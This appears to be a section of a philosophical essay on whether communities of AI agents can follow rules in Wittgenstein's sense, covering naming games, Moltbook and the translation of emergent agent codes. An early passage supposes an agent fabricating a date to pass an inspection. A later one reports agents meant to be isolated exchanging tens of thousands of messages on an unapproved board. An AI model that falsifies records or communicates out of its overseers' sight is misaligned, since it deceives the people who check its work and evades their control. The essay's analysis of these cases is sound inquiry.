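Another reply is that agents could have something of their own to lose if they had lasting goals. Suppose the five agents with the repair log keep their memories and have to pay for their computing time out of what they earn from repairs. A missing date could lead one of them to repair the wrong machine and run short of money. That would give them a stake in the log that the agents in the naming game never had in their letters.

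But an agent can have something to lose without caring about the rule. If it runs out of money whenever an inspection finds an undated entry, it has a good reason to make up a date. An experimenter could test for this by letting an agent find an entry whose date nobody knows, before an inspection that would accept any date. An agent that cared only about its income would invent one, while an agent that cared about the log would leave the date blank or write that it was unknown, and accept the loss. Even then, a critic could ask whether the agent cared about the log or was only doing what its trainers had wanted.

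## What "without humans" would have to mean

An agent that leaves an unknown date blank may only be doing what its trainers wanted, and its trainers were people. A group of agents can therefore have no human members and still depend on people in other ways. Someone who claims that a practice exists without humans may mean any of the following:

- no human takes part in the interaction;
- no human sets the game, the reward or the prompt;
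- nothing in the agents derives from human language;
- the practice counts as following rules even if no human recognises it.

Existing systems meet some of these conditions and fail others.

| Condition | Networks trained from scratch | Language-model agents in a designed game | Agents on open platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human takes part | Met. | Met in most experiments. | Uncertain. People can post through their agents. |
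| No human sets the game, reward or prompt | Not met. Researchers write the task and the reward. | Not met. Researchers write the rules, the points and the prompt. | Not met, but people leave more open. |
| Nothing derives from human language | Met, or nearly. | Not met. | Not met. |
| No human recognition needed | Doubtful. Only the researchers can check the answers. | Doubtful in the naming game, where agents cannot object. | Possible, since agents can criticise one another. |

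Networks trained from scratch come closest to doing without human language. Wu and Xiao stress that their networks, unlike Wittgenstein's builder and his assistant, start with no conventions or shared history. They take this to show that a language game can arise from nothing. But they supplied the symbols and the formula for a correct answer. Other signalling experiments use image networks trained on photographs that people had labelled, so those networks have already learned some human categories.

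Programs that play the board game Go show a similar mixture. Lyre (2019) describes in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from a database of millions of human moves and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 after learning only by playing against itself, though people still gave it the rules of Go.

A group that humans set up can still have rules of its own. If a teacher gives some children a ball and a yard, and the children agree that a ball over the wall is out, that rule is theirs even though the teacher set up the game. Similarly, researchers decided that agents in the naming game would gain points by matching, but they did not decide which letter each of Claude's populations would settle on. Agents can also communicate without people intending them to. In August, METR (2026), an organisation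 that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved.

Whether a practice needs human recognition depends less on the system than on what rule-following is. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) takes from Wittgenstein the idea that seeing others as human is a matter of attitude and extends it to AI, arguing that people who grow up with AI much as they grow up with other people will have the same attitudes towards both. This may well explain how people come to treat a chatbot as a speaker. But if their attitude makes it a speaker, agents that no human has met cannot be speakers unless they can take the same attitude towards one another.

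The members of an isolated tribe were following rules before any anthropologist discovered them, because they were already judging one another. A communitarian can say the same of machines that judge one another.

### Whether training makes a model a past member

Language-model agents clearly fail the condition about human language. The consequences depend on whether training made them members of a human community or only gave them its records. This difference matters under the past-tense thesis, which says that a rule-follower must once have taken part in a group whose members followed rules.

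Developers first train a model to predict text. A program takes a passage that somebody wrote and adjusts the model's weights to make each word the person used more probable, given the words before it. Developers then usually train the model further on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. Many of these examples and ratings come from people.

The later stage gives the better case for membership. People judge the model's own output, and it answers differently afterwards, like a pupil who has been corrected. People also talk to the finished model, ask it to explain itself and tell it when it is wrong. In *Understanding AI* (2024), Lyre argues that people have a "social grounding" to the extent that they participate in the language games of their community. In his view, language models become participants to the extent that people include them, just as children gradually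 grow into a language. He thinks their social grounding is still weak because they can only produce language.

Lyre's earlier work also gives the records some importance. He says that translation programs have an "indirect grounding" because they learn from texts written by people who were talking about real things. A program trained on many texts about rivers and bridges can learn a good deal about how the two are related without having seen either.

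But having information about a community is different from belonging to it. Someone who has read every letter a family wrote over a century might be able to predict what the aunt will say about the next wedding and still not be part of the family. The people who wrote a model's training text were not talking to it and could not reject anything it said. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise argues that fitting a pattern is not enough without a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

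Learning to predict text also differs from being corrected, because the training program treats whatever somebody wrote as the right answer. Suppose someone wrote "recieve" in a forum post. If the model predicted "receive", the program adjusts it towards the misspelling, at least in passages like that one. A teacher reading the post would correct the writer. The training text also contains "receive" far more often, along with many examples of people correcting each other's spelling, so the model can learn what people count as a mistake. But during this stage nobody treats anything the model does as a mistake by that standard.

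The Go programs give another reason for doubt. If learning from records made a program a past member of a community, AlphaGo would once have belonged to the community of Go players, but AlphaGo Zero would not. On the past-tense thesis, AlphaGo might then be able to follow the rules of Go, while AlphaGo Zero, which beat it 100 times, could not. It seems more sensible to treat the two programs alike, as Lyre does with chess programs. On his reading of Wittgenstein, none of them plays chess, because they have no part in the shared, public practice of playing games.

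A model that has only learned to predict text is a product of human records. Ratings bring it closer to membership in a limited way, because the model cannot question a rating or rate anyone else. Small children cannot question much either, but the adults who correct them expect them to start arguing back in a few years, and usually let them.

If training counts as membership, the five agents with the repair log meet the past-tense condition, but only because their language came from a human community. They are like emigrants who settle on an empty island and go on speaking English. Their group is a branch of human practice, even if no human ever visits. If training does not count, the past-tense thesis excludes them, because there was no earlier community of machines. Either way, the thesis rules out a community of machines that is independent of people. This does not follow if only present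 membership matters, because then it is irrelevant where an agent learned to speak.

A branch can still become a community of its own. After a few generations, the emigrants may use "supper" for a meal at noon. At first, someone who remembers England may call this wrong, and others may agree. The emigrants have their own standard once they correct newcomers by the island's usage and no longer care what people say in England. Every human community learned its language from an earlier one, so inheriting a language cannot disqualify a group.

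The same test applies to agents. Suppose the agents with the repair log have come to write "closed" when a machine is working again but still needs an inspection. A new agent writes "closed" only after the inspection, as most people would. If the others correct it by pointing to how they use the word in the log, they are applying their own standard, even though they write in English. If they give way as soon as the newcomer cites ordinary usage, people still set the standard. Barrie and Törnberg's complaint about leaked training data is about where agents got their strategy, not whose standard they apply.

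### A country that lasts two minutes

Diane Proudfoot (2004), in *Robots and Rule-following*, gives history a larger role. She reads Wittgenstein as the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. She compares him with Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's. Turing considered only the machine's behaviour, while Wittgenstein also considered its history and environment, and neither looked for intelligence in something hidden inside it. Proudfoot concludes that most future computers and robots, and perhaps all of them, will not use language, possess concepts or reason.

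Her later paper *Can a Robot Smile?* (2013) shows how such an argument works in a particular case. Kismet was a robot head that moved its features into a smiling shape when, for example, a person appeared after a period with nothing to look at. Proudfoot argues that the smile was not friendly, kindly or malicious, because Kismet did nothing else that belongs to friendliness, kindness or malice. On her reading, people learn to smile through training, and a smile gets its significance from this training and its place in human life. A robot can therefore make the shape of a smile without smiling, just as someone can move chess pieces in accordance with the rules without playing chess.

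Babies are a problem for this account because they have hardly any history. Wittgenstein said that a newborn cannot be friendly or malicious, and Proudfoot notes that by his criteria a baby doesn't smile either, although psychologists generally date social smiling to about two months of age. She replies that a baby's smile is much closer to an adult's than Kismet's is, because it varies more and occurs in many more situations. She adds that Wittgenstein allowed babies a primitive way of expressing desires. But if the required background can build up gradually, a group of machines that stayed together long enough might acquire some of it too. That makes Proudfoot's earlier conclusion about future machines look too sweeping, unless the background has to be human.

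Wittgenstein separates behaviour from history most sharply in a thought experiment in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (part VI, section 34). A god creates a country that exists for only two minutes and is an exact copy of a part of England, with everything that goes on there. One of its inhabitants does exactly what an English mathematician does when he is calculating. Wittgenstein asks whether we should say that this man is calculating. He suggests we could imagine a past and a continuation of the two minutes that would make us call the activity something different. The figures on the paper might have been part of a prayer, for instance, or a pattern for a carpet.

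Lyre cites the example to show how far Wittgenstein makes rules depend on practice. An individualist can reply that the man would explain his sum if anyone asked, and would notice if he forgot to carry a digit. If the god had let the country last, its people would have gone on doing sums as people in England do. It seems arbitrary to say that he isn't calculating just because he will soon vanish.

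The example also shows that needing a community is different from needing a history. The man is not alone. In a school down the road, a teacher may be telling a child that her answer is wrong. If what matters is how the members of a group treat one another now, the country has everything it needs for those two minutes. On the past-tense thesis it has nothing to start from, because its people never took part in anything before, and the schooldays they remember never happened.

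A population of agents that researchers switch on for one experiment resembles this country in that it appears all at once and disappears when the experiment ends. But agents that begin the naming game with empty memories acquire a past. By the time they settle on M, they have had hundreds of interactions, and each new choice of M follows earlier ones. In remark 199, Wittgenstein requires repetition but doesn't specify how long it must take, and computers can fit many occasions into a short time. However, at no point in this past did one agent tell another that it was wrong.

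The tests with committed minorities resemble the two-minute country more closely, because the researchers invented the agents' records of agreement. Another population could have reached the same agreement through play and ended up with identical records. Nobody could then tell the two apart by their behaviour. On a view that considers only behaviour, the difference between them doesn't matter, but on Proudfoot's reading it should, because only the second has the history that its records describe.

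She would be right about some questions. A woman who falsely remembers promising to feed a neighbour's cat has made no promise, even if she turns up with the cat food. But a false history can start a real rule. Suppose a forger writes a charter that gives a town a market every Thursday, and the people believe it. Once they have held the market for some years and fined those who sold on other days, Thursday really is market day. Similarly, if agents treated an invented record as a standard and held one another to it, they would have a rule from then on.

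The language model that runs the agents also has a much longer past than the experiment. Unlike the two-minute mathematician, who never learned arithmetic, the model was actually trained. But every copy shares that past, which comes from the developers' work and other people's writing, and the agents did not go through it together. Whether it is the right history therefore depends on whether training on human text can count as taking part in a human practice.

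### Moltbook

Laboratory populations of agents seldom last long or have much to talk about. Moltbook, an online forum that admits only AI agents as members, seemed to be a community that developed on its own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that it opened on 28 January 2026 and that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. They posted in topic groups called "submolts" and commented on one another's posts. Some discussed whether they were conscious, some announced a religion called Crustafarianism, and some seemed to be inventing a private language. Screenshots soon spread around the world.

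*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as an "agent-only" society of over two million registered agents, with no human users in the loop. But Li reports that the security company Wiz, examining the platform's unprotected database, had found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at that time, or one for every 88 agents. 404 Media found that anybody could use the exposed system to post as any agent. The number of registered agents is also a poor measure of how many take part. In the two weeks that Li studied, 55,932 agents posted or commented.

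Li tried to find out how many agents were acting on their own. The software that runs them, OpenClaw, wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to look at the forum and decide whether to write something. A person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregular each agent's posting was:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

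Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The average gap is 4 hours for both, but the irregularity is about 0.18 for the first agent and 1.30 for the second. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were influenced by humans and the rest were in between.

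These percentages are rough. An agent may post irregularly because its computer was off or because nothing prompted it to post. Li compared the timing with promotional language and details of the owners' accounts and found no significant connection with either. A 44-hour shutdown was supposed to be the main test of the method, but Li gives conflicting accounts of which agents came back first. A regular schedule is also weak evidence of independence, since an owner can set an agent to advertise something every four hours.

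Li looked for the first post on each of six themes from the famous episodes. None came from a clearly autonomous agent, and four showed signs of human involvement. An agent that posted irregularly founded Crustafarianism on 29 January by announcing that 63 prophet seats remained. Agents often wrote about "my human", but the platform's instructions had suggested that they share something they had helped their human with. Li could not determine where the talk of a secret language came from, and announcing such a language does not show that agents can use one.

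People also shape the agents that nobody is prompting. Owners give their agents a personality in a file, and the platform suggests topics. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that the agents have other jobs, such as personal assistant or programmer, and compares them to software developers who visit a programming forum alongside their work. The agents therefore have what Rhees found missing in Wittgenstein's builders, a life outside one activity, but that life consists largely of working for people. Moltbook also has human owners. Meta acquired it in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

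Researchers disagree about how much the agents influenced one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for about a month. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular submolts and enforced those norms even across submolt boundaries. If so, agents on Moltbook corrected one another, which agents in the naming game could not do. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found instead that agents adapted little to one another and developed no stable shared points of reference.

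Both findings could be true. Agents that read the same description of a submolt may all write in the style it specifies without learning anything from each other. They may even tell an outsider to do the same because the description mentions it. They would then be enforcing a norm, but one that the description's author had given to each of them separately.

Agents replied to each other so rarely that criticism probably didn't often change anything. Li cites a study in which more than 93% of comments received no reply. When one agent had commented on another's posts, the other had done the same in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) mentions a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, so most posts got little approval. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting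 there is social at all or "largely an as-if performance". These figures suggest that much of the activity consisted of agents posting in the same place without interacting.

Agents can also become less dependent on their owners without becoming less dependent on people. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents on the platform drifted from the roles their owners had given them towards the kind of behaviour found in their training data, most of which other people wrote.

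## Understanding a practice in which no human takes part

Agents could instead drift towards habits that no person has ever had. If they gave up English for a code of their own, people would have to work out from outside whether the agents were following rules, as an explorer would in a country whose language she doesn't know.

### The explorer and the lion

In remark 206 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language she doesn't know. He asks when she would say that the people there were giving orders, obeying them or rebelling against them. He answers that we rely on common human behaviour to interpret an unknown language. If a woman calls out, a boy brings her water and she nods, the explorer can guess what the call meant, because people everywhere get thirsty and ask one another for things.

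In remark 207 this method fails. The people carry on the usual human activities and seem to talk, but their sounds have no regular connection to their actions, so nobody can learn their language. Yet the sounds have some function, because if one of the people is gagged, their actions fall into confusion. Wittgenstein says there is not enough regularity for us to call this a language.

Wu and Xiao's networks could likewise only guess without their messages, although their code has the regularity that is missing in the strange country. But regularity may not be enough. In remark 200, two people yell and stamp their feet in a way that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess. Wittgenstein asks what right we would have to say that they were playing a game. So being able to translate their behavior into something familiar does not settle what they are doing.

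Philosophers disagree about what the explorer relies on. According to *Philosophical Investigations 206*, Baker and Hacker think the common behaviour of mankind gives an interpreter "essential leverage". Machines that never eat, sleep or get hurt would give her much less of it. The German philosopher Eike von Savigny considers "the common behaviour of mankind" a misleading translation. He takes Wittgenstein to mean the ways of acting that the people of the foreign country share with one another. A population of agents could also share ways of acting, so on his reading the explorer could at least begin to interpret them.

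Wittgenstein's best-known remark on the subject is "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before it, he mentions travellers who have mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions and still do not understand its people. So he probably means that we could know the lion's words and still not understand it. The remark is exaggerated if it covers everything a lion might say, because a thin lion that said "I'm hungry" while watching a herd of zebras would be easy to understand.

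Language-model agents have people's words but not their hunger, almost the reverse of the lion, which gets hungry and frightened as people do but has no words. Someone could read every entry in the agents' log and still not know why they had spent a whole night arguing about a date.

### Selling wood by the area it covers

Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (part I, sections 143 to 152) describes a stranger case, in which people price wood by the area a pile covers, whatever its height. A pile that covers 2 square metres and is 1 metre high might cost 20 coins. If the seller spreads the same logs over 4 square metres, the pile is half as high and costs 40 coins. Wittgenstein imagines spreading out the logs in front of the wood-sellers to convince them that the wider pile contains no more wood. They might reply that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. He says we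 would presumably conclude that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood".

Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* explains how the philosopher Barry Stroud read the example. Stroud thought Wittgenstein was avoiding two views. On one, which goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, the wood-sellers must be insane. On the other, they just count and calculate differently. They seem comprehensible at first, but Stroud argued in 1965 that they become harder to understand as we fill in the details. We would have to ask, for example, whether a plank becomes more wood when someone lays it flat instead of standing it on its edge. If a man lifts the heaviest bundle he can manage and then drops it so that the logs scatter, we would also have to ask whether he has just lifted more wood than he can lift.

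*Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity* argues that Stroud is closer to Wittgenstein than the British philosopher Michael Dummett was, but that Stroud overlooks the role of decision. Some differences between practices seem to be matters of decision. If the five agents with the repair log decide that spelling corrections need no date, a person may find this inconvenient but can easily understand it. Stroud's difficulty arises when practices differ in something as basic as "more" and "less".

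A different background can make even the wood-sellers easier to understand. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein advises anyone who thinks that our concepts are absolutely the correct ones to imagine some very general facts of nature being different. Suppose that in the wood-sellers' country only the top layer of a pile ever dries, so the logs underneath are useless as fuel. Spreading the logs out then gives the buyer more firewood, and the price makes sense, but it does so because the wood-sellers are now reasonable by our standards.

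### A dilemma about interpretation

This suggests that nobody could justifiably say that a community of AI agents follows rules independently of people. If people can interpret the agents' practice, they do so by finding in it what they themselves would call mistakes, corrections and reasons. They are then judging the agents by human standards and taking them into the human community, as Kripke says we do with Crusoe. If people cannot interpret the practice, they have no grounds for saying that the agents follow rules rather than merely behave regularly.

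Interpreters have to use their own concepts, including the concept of a mistake, but they need not rely on their own views about which acts are mistakes. An anthropologist can report that in a certain village it is wrong to enter the hut without a leaf, even though she sees no harm in it. It is wrong there because of how the villagers treat one another.

A human trying to understand the agents could not disagree with them about everything. The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained why in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). An interpreter of an unknown language knows neither what a speaker believes nor what his words mean, and she needs each to work out the other. She has to start by assuming that he is right about most things, as she sees them. Davidson's example of a small disagreement concerns ketches and yawls, both two-masted boats. If a friend looks at a ketch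 and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged where the smaller mast stands, or he may use the word differently. We can ask which it is only because he agrees with us about masts, sails and most other things.

In Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), David Cerbone finds a similar limit in Frege's work. Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours, and said they would suffer from a "hitherto unknown kind of madness". This remark treats logic as rules for how one ought to think, which such beings would break. But Frege also held that people can contradict each other only if they talk about the same things and share a logic. If each person used "moon" for her own idea, two people arguing about the moon would disagree no more than two people who each cried "Ouch". On this second view, beings who rejected logic altogether would not be making judgements at all. If the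 agents recorded in their log that a machine was both running and not running, and none of them objected, a reader should therefore look for another meaning of "running" before concluding that the agents had a logic of their own.

So people can interpret agents only if they agree with them about a good deal, but this does not make the agents' rules human ones. In the last chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom compares two ways of interpreting something from outside. People may say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, but if nothing in the program keeps track of anyone's commitments, it has this aim only because they treat it as having one. A community whose members keep track of one another's commitments, however, has norms that do not depend on a visitor's interpretation. Brandom thinks that a visitor who understands such a community ends up treating its members much as they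 treat one another, so that interpreting them becomes a way of taking part. He can therefore accept that she includes them in her own community, while holding that she is recognising norms they already had.

An outsider's own judgement still matters on this view. When the guards beat a man who had shown the right leaf in poor light, she has to decide whether they misapplied their rule or whether the rule requires a leaf that they can see. She can ask villagers. If agents corrected the interpreter, as they might correct a new agent that used "closed" in the ordinary English sense, that would be a good sign that the standard is theirs.

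*Asymmetric Communication* argues that behaviour could never settle whether machines have commitments, because having commitments means holding a position in a practice where participants assess one another, not having a capability that a test could detect. It leaves open whether machines could acquire this position in future institutions. The argument is convincing for tests of a single model. But someone's position in a group shows in how the others respond to what she does, and an anthropologist studying a village has no other evidence of the villagers' positions.

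### When nobody can translate

Davidson would reject the other half of the dilemma too. He argued that any evidence that an activity is impossible to interpret is also evidence that it is not speech. If he is right, no language is impossible to translate.

Davidson also considers whether people could learn of such a language through an intermediary. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that he is translating Plutonian, which we cannot translate ourselves. Davidson replies that we would then have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. People might well ask a language model to explain a code that other agents had invented, and they would be in the same position. They could trust the explanation only as far as they could check it, for example by using it to predict what the agents would do next.

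The American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson makes what exists depend on what we can understand. People who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand modern physics, but physicists would still be talking about something. Likewise, there may be beings whose talk we cannot understand. The objection seems right, at least if "translate" means putting something into terms people can understand now.

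A claim can be true even when nobody has grounds for it. Nobody could read the Linear B tablets from Knossos and Pylos until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952, but the clerks who wrote them more than 3,000 years earlier had made correct and incorrect entries. The comparison is imperfect because archaeologists had grounds for calling the marks writing before they could translate them. They knew that people had made the tablets, and they could recognise numerals and pictures of jars. If machines invented a code, people might have neither a translation nor such grounds. They should then say that they do not know whether the machines follow rules.

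A follower of Kripke may object that this treats rule-following as a hidden fact, whereas Kripke's solution only describes when speakers may say that someone follows a rule. But those speakers might be the agents themselves. If the agents had grounds for saying it of one another, they would still have those grounds even if people had none.

### Matching messages with phrases

Researchers who decode artificial codes face the explorer's problem in a simple form. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes an early method for translating the messages of networks that had learned to cooperate by exchanging lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must reach their destinations without colliding. Nobody speaks both English and the networks' code, so the researchers paid people to play the same game while sending each other messages, and recorded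 nearly 400 games. They then matched each network message with the human phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about the sender's situation.

Suppose that a car is equally likely to be at the crossing or away from it, and that the players send messages with these invented probabilities:

| Sender's situation | Network sends message Z | Person sends "crossing" | Person sends "okay" |
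|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Away from the crossing | 10% | 5% | 95% |
| **Probability, given the message, that the car is at the crossing** | 90% | 89% | 39% |

The last row is the first row divided by the sum of the first two. For "crossing", this is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89. Message Z and "crossing" would leave a listener with nearly the same belief, so "crossing" is the better translation. A simpler method would be to choose the phrase that people use most often where the networks use Z. That phrase would be "okay", which people in those situations would say about 64% of the time. But they say it nearly everywhere, so a listener learns little from it.

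Andreas and colleagues measure the difference between the two beliefs like this, adding up over the possible situations:

distance = sum of [belief after message × log(belief after message ÷ belief after phrase)]

The distance is 0 if the beliefs are identical. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.0006 between Z and "crossing" and about 0.58 between Z and "okay". The full method also averages over what the listener can see for itself. The researchers proved that in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) of its expected reward by relying on translations whose distance is at most D. If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

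Andreas and colleagues could instead have matched messages by what they make a listener do. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and another has words only for "few" and "many" sides. A listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. Suppose the hexagon is large, the other many-sided shape is small and the shape with few sides is large. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever but believe something false about the shape, while translating it as "many" is closer to the truth but may make him pull the wrong lever. Andreas and colleagues preferred to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them.

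The method worked well for naming colours but less well for the driving game. In the test, a listener received a translated message and had to say which of two situations the sender had been in, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program that imitated human listeners was right 57% of the time when it received the networks' messages translated into English. A network that received translated human messages was right 61% of the time, and networks using their own code were right 85% of the time. The 57% is a rough figure because the program agreed with real people in only 77% of cases.

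### Translating without a shared game

The people who played the driving game supplied the common behaviour that the explorer relies on. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to do without human players. In their games, a sender sees a photograph and sends six symbols from a set of 64, and a receiver has to pick the photograph out of ten. They collected the messages and, separately, many English captions for photographs, but never told the translation program which caption belonged with which message.

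The program first learned English and then the patterns in the code. It then practised by translating sentences into the other language and trying to recover the originals, and by repairing sentences that the researchers had damaged. Levy and colleagues compared its translations with captions that people had written for the same photographs. Their main measure, BLEU, scores the overlap in words and word sequences from 0 to 100.

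| The other nine photographs | Receiver picks the right one | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| chosen at random | 80% | 6.85 |
| from nine other categories | 78% | 9.21 |
| from the same broad group, such as animals | 77% | 6.08 |
| from the same category, such as giraffes | 71% | 7.41 |

These scores are low, but messages from untrained networks scored only 0.071, and the same program scored 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English. The comparison with Chinese is not quite fair, since the program had far fewer Chinese captions than coded messages, but it shows that a low score can reflect a weak translator rather than a meaningless text.

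Another measure compares each translation directly with the photograph. The best codes scored 0.19, human captions 0.29 and the untrained networks 0.15, so the translations closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained networks and human captions. They usually named the main subject but sometimes added things that were not in the picture. One ended with "and a mouse", although no mouse was visible. Levy and colleagues suspect that the program padded its sentences to the usual length of a caption.

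A program that has learned English from captions will tend to produce captions, whatever the message was about. Levy and colleagues suspect that when all ten photographs showed the same kind of thing, the networks described camera angle, background or size. Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks succeeded even with random noise. A translation such as "a giraffe in a field" could therefore match the photograph even if the message meant only that most of the picture was green. Levy and colleagues propose a useful check for future work, which is to translate a message into English and back into the code, then see how well the receiver does with the result.

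Their program also had to learn each new code from scratch. When networks played the same game from different random starting points, how well the program translated one code's message about a photograph did not predict how well it translated another code's message about the same photograph. At most about 7% of the test messages were new, so the networks mostly reused messages from training. Translating these messages can't show how the networks would extend the code to something unfamiliar.

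### What counts as a mistake in the code

Both methods infer meaning from the messages agents send, so they can help people predict when an agent will send a message and how another will respond. They do not show which uses of a message the agents would count as mistakes. In the invented example, networks send Z in 10% of the situations in which they are away from the crossing. These may be slips, or the networks may use Z for any car at or about to reach the crossing. The calculation gives the same translation in both cases, because it treats every use as part of what a listener learns from Z. Similarly, an account of the bad adder's dispositions would include her wrong answers but would not show that they are wrong.

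A researcher can often judge a signal by the designers' standard, which counts collisions and delays as bad. If a car sends Z while it is far away and another car brakes unnecessarily, she can say that the signal failed. Andreas and colleagues hope that translation will help people diagnose a system's errors, and it may well help with errors of this kind. But the translation doesn't show whether the networks hold one another to any standard.

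To find that out, she would have to study both when agents send unusual messages and what happens afterward. Wittgenstein remarks that false moves can exist only as exceptions, because if they became the rule, the game in which they were false would no longer exist. So rare uses are a good place to look for mistakes. But a rare use can also be a joke, a new idea or a correct report of something rare, so rarity alone does not show that a use is wrong.

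### Alien content and exotic minds

The messages might also express something for which people have no words. Cappelen and Dever (2024) explore this possibility in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They use "content" for what a message says or represents, and "metasemantics" for an account of what gives it that content. An AI system's symbol might stand for a category that no human language has a word for, or it might get its meaning from something that plays no such role for human words. In the abstract of their talk *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics*, they ask how we could recognise such contents as contents at all, and describe much of the work as exploratory.

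Some translations may be bad because the agents' symbols mark distinctions that people don't make. If a symbol covers photographs of a cabin and a telephone but not of a house, every English word for it will be wrong in some cases. People could learn to use the symbol if they can perceive what the photographs have in common, just as wine tasters learn to make new distinctions. If only an instrument can detect that common feature, people could still learn when to expect the symbol.

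Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, concludes that GPT-4's output does not yet mean anything on Cappelen and Dever's earlier theory of what AI output means. Their theory builds on Timothy Williamson's idea that the correct theory of what a speaker's words refer to is the one that maximises the speaker's knowledge. Cappelen and Dever adapt this idea because, they point out, we do not care about what an AI system knows. A theory that made meaning depend on what people care about would imply that a code agents use only among themselves means nothing until some person takes an interest in it. It would be strange to say the same about the language of an isolated tribe.

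The philosopher Matti Eklund points out that whether AI systems really understand a language is a separate question from how their language relates to ours. Similarly, whether agents follow rules is a separate question from how familiar their behavior is to us. Agents could enforce a familiar rule about dates in symbols that no human can read, and networks could sort pictures in ways foreign to us without treating any way of sorting them as wrong. So strange content is not evidence for or against rule-following.

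Murray Shanahan, a British AI researcher, takes a more practical approach to strange minds. In his essay "Conscious Exotica" (2016), he compares possible minds by how human-like their behaviour is and by their capacity for consciousness, and asks about beings that might be conscious but very unlike us. He draws on Wittgenstein to resist the idea of a mind hidden from everyone in principle. People learn about an octopus by spending time with it in a world they share, and he suggests that we would have to find a way to arrange such an encounter with more exotic beings.

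Shanahan writes about consciousness, but his advice suits rules at least as well, because someone who joins a practice can make a mistake and see what happens, while someone who only reads the messages cannot. He is also cautious about language models, whose human-like talk he compares to playing a role. Nobody suspects the octopus of imitating people when it seems curious, because it did not learn its behaviour from descriptions of them. That suspicion is reasonable when an agent objects to a missing date in fluent English. An objection in a code that the agents had developed without human text would be harder to explain as imitation, but people would also find it harder to recognise.

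### What an outsider could find out

Suppose the five agents with the repair log have replaced English with a code that no human can read. A researcher notices that nearly every entry ends with one of a small set of symbols. When an entry lacks one, another agent usually sends "vek", and the first agent sends the entry again with a symbol added. She can test this by secretly removing the final symbol from some entries. If "vek" follows, she has good evidence that the agents respond to the missing symbol, although she may not know what the symbol means.

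She could not yet claim that "vek" is a criticism. Networked computers automatically send each other requests to resend damaged data, and nobody thinks they are criticising one another. As with agents that write English, she would need to see whether these agents ever accept an explanation for a missing symbol or object to a mistaken "vek". If they did, she could reasonably say that they treat the final symbol as something an entry ought to have. Her evidence would still fit other rules, as her evidence about her neighbours does.

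If she found no such responses, there could still be a rule, because the agents might object in a way she had not thought of, such as by quietly giving less work to an agent whose entries they distrusted. She could also be wrong about why an entry needs its symbol. It might be a date, as it was when the agents wrote English, or it might have become a formality they insist on, like "Yours sincerely" at the end of a letter. She could write an entry without the symbol and wait for an answer.
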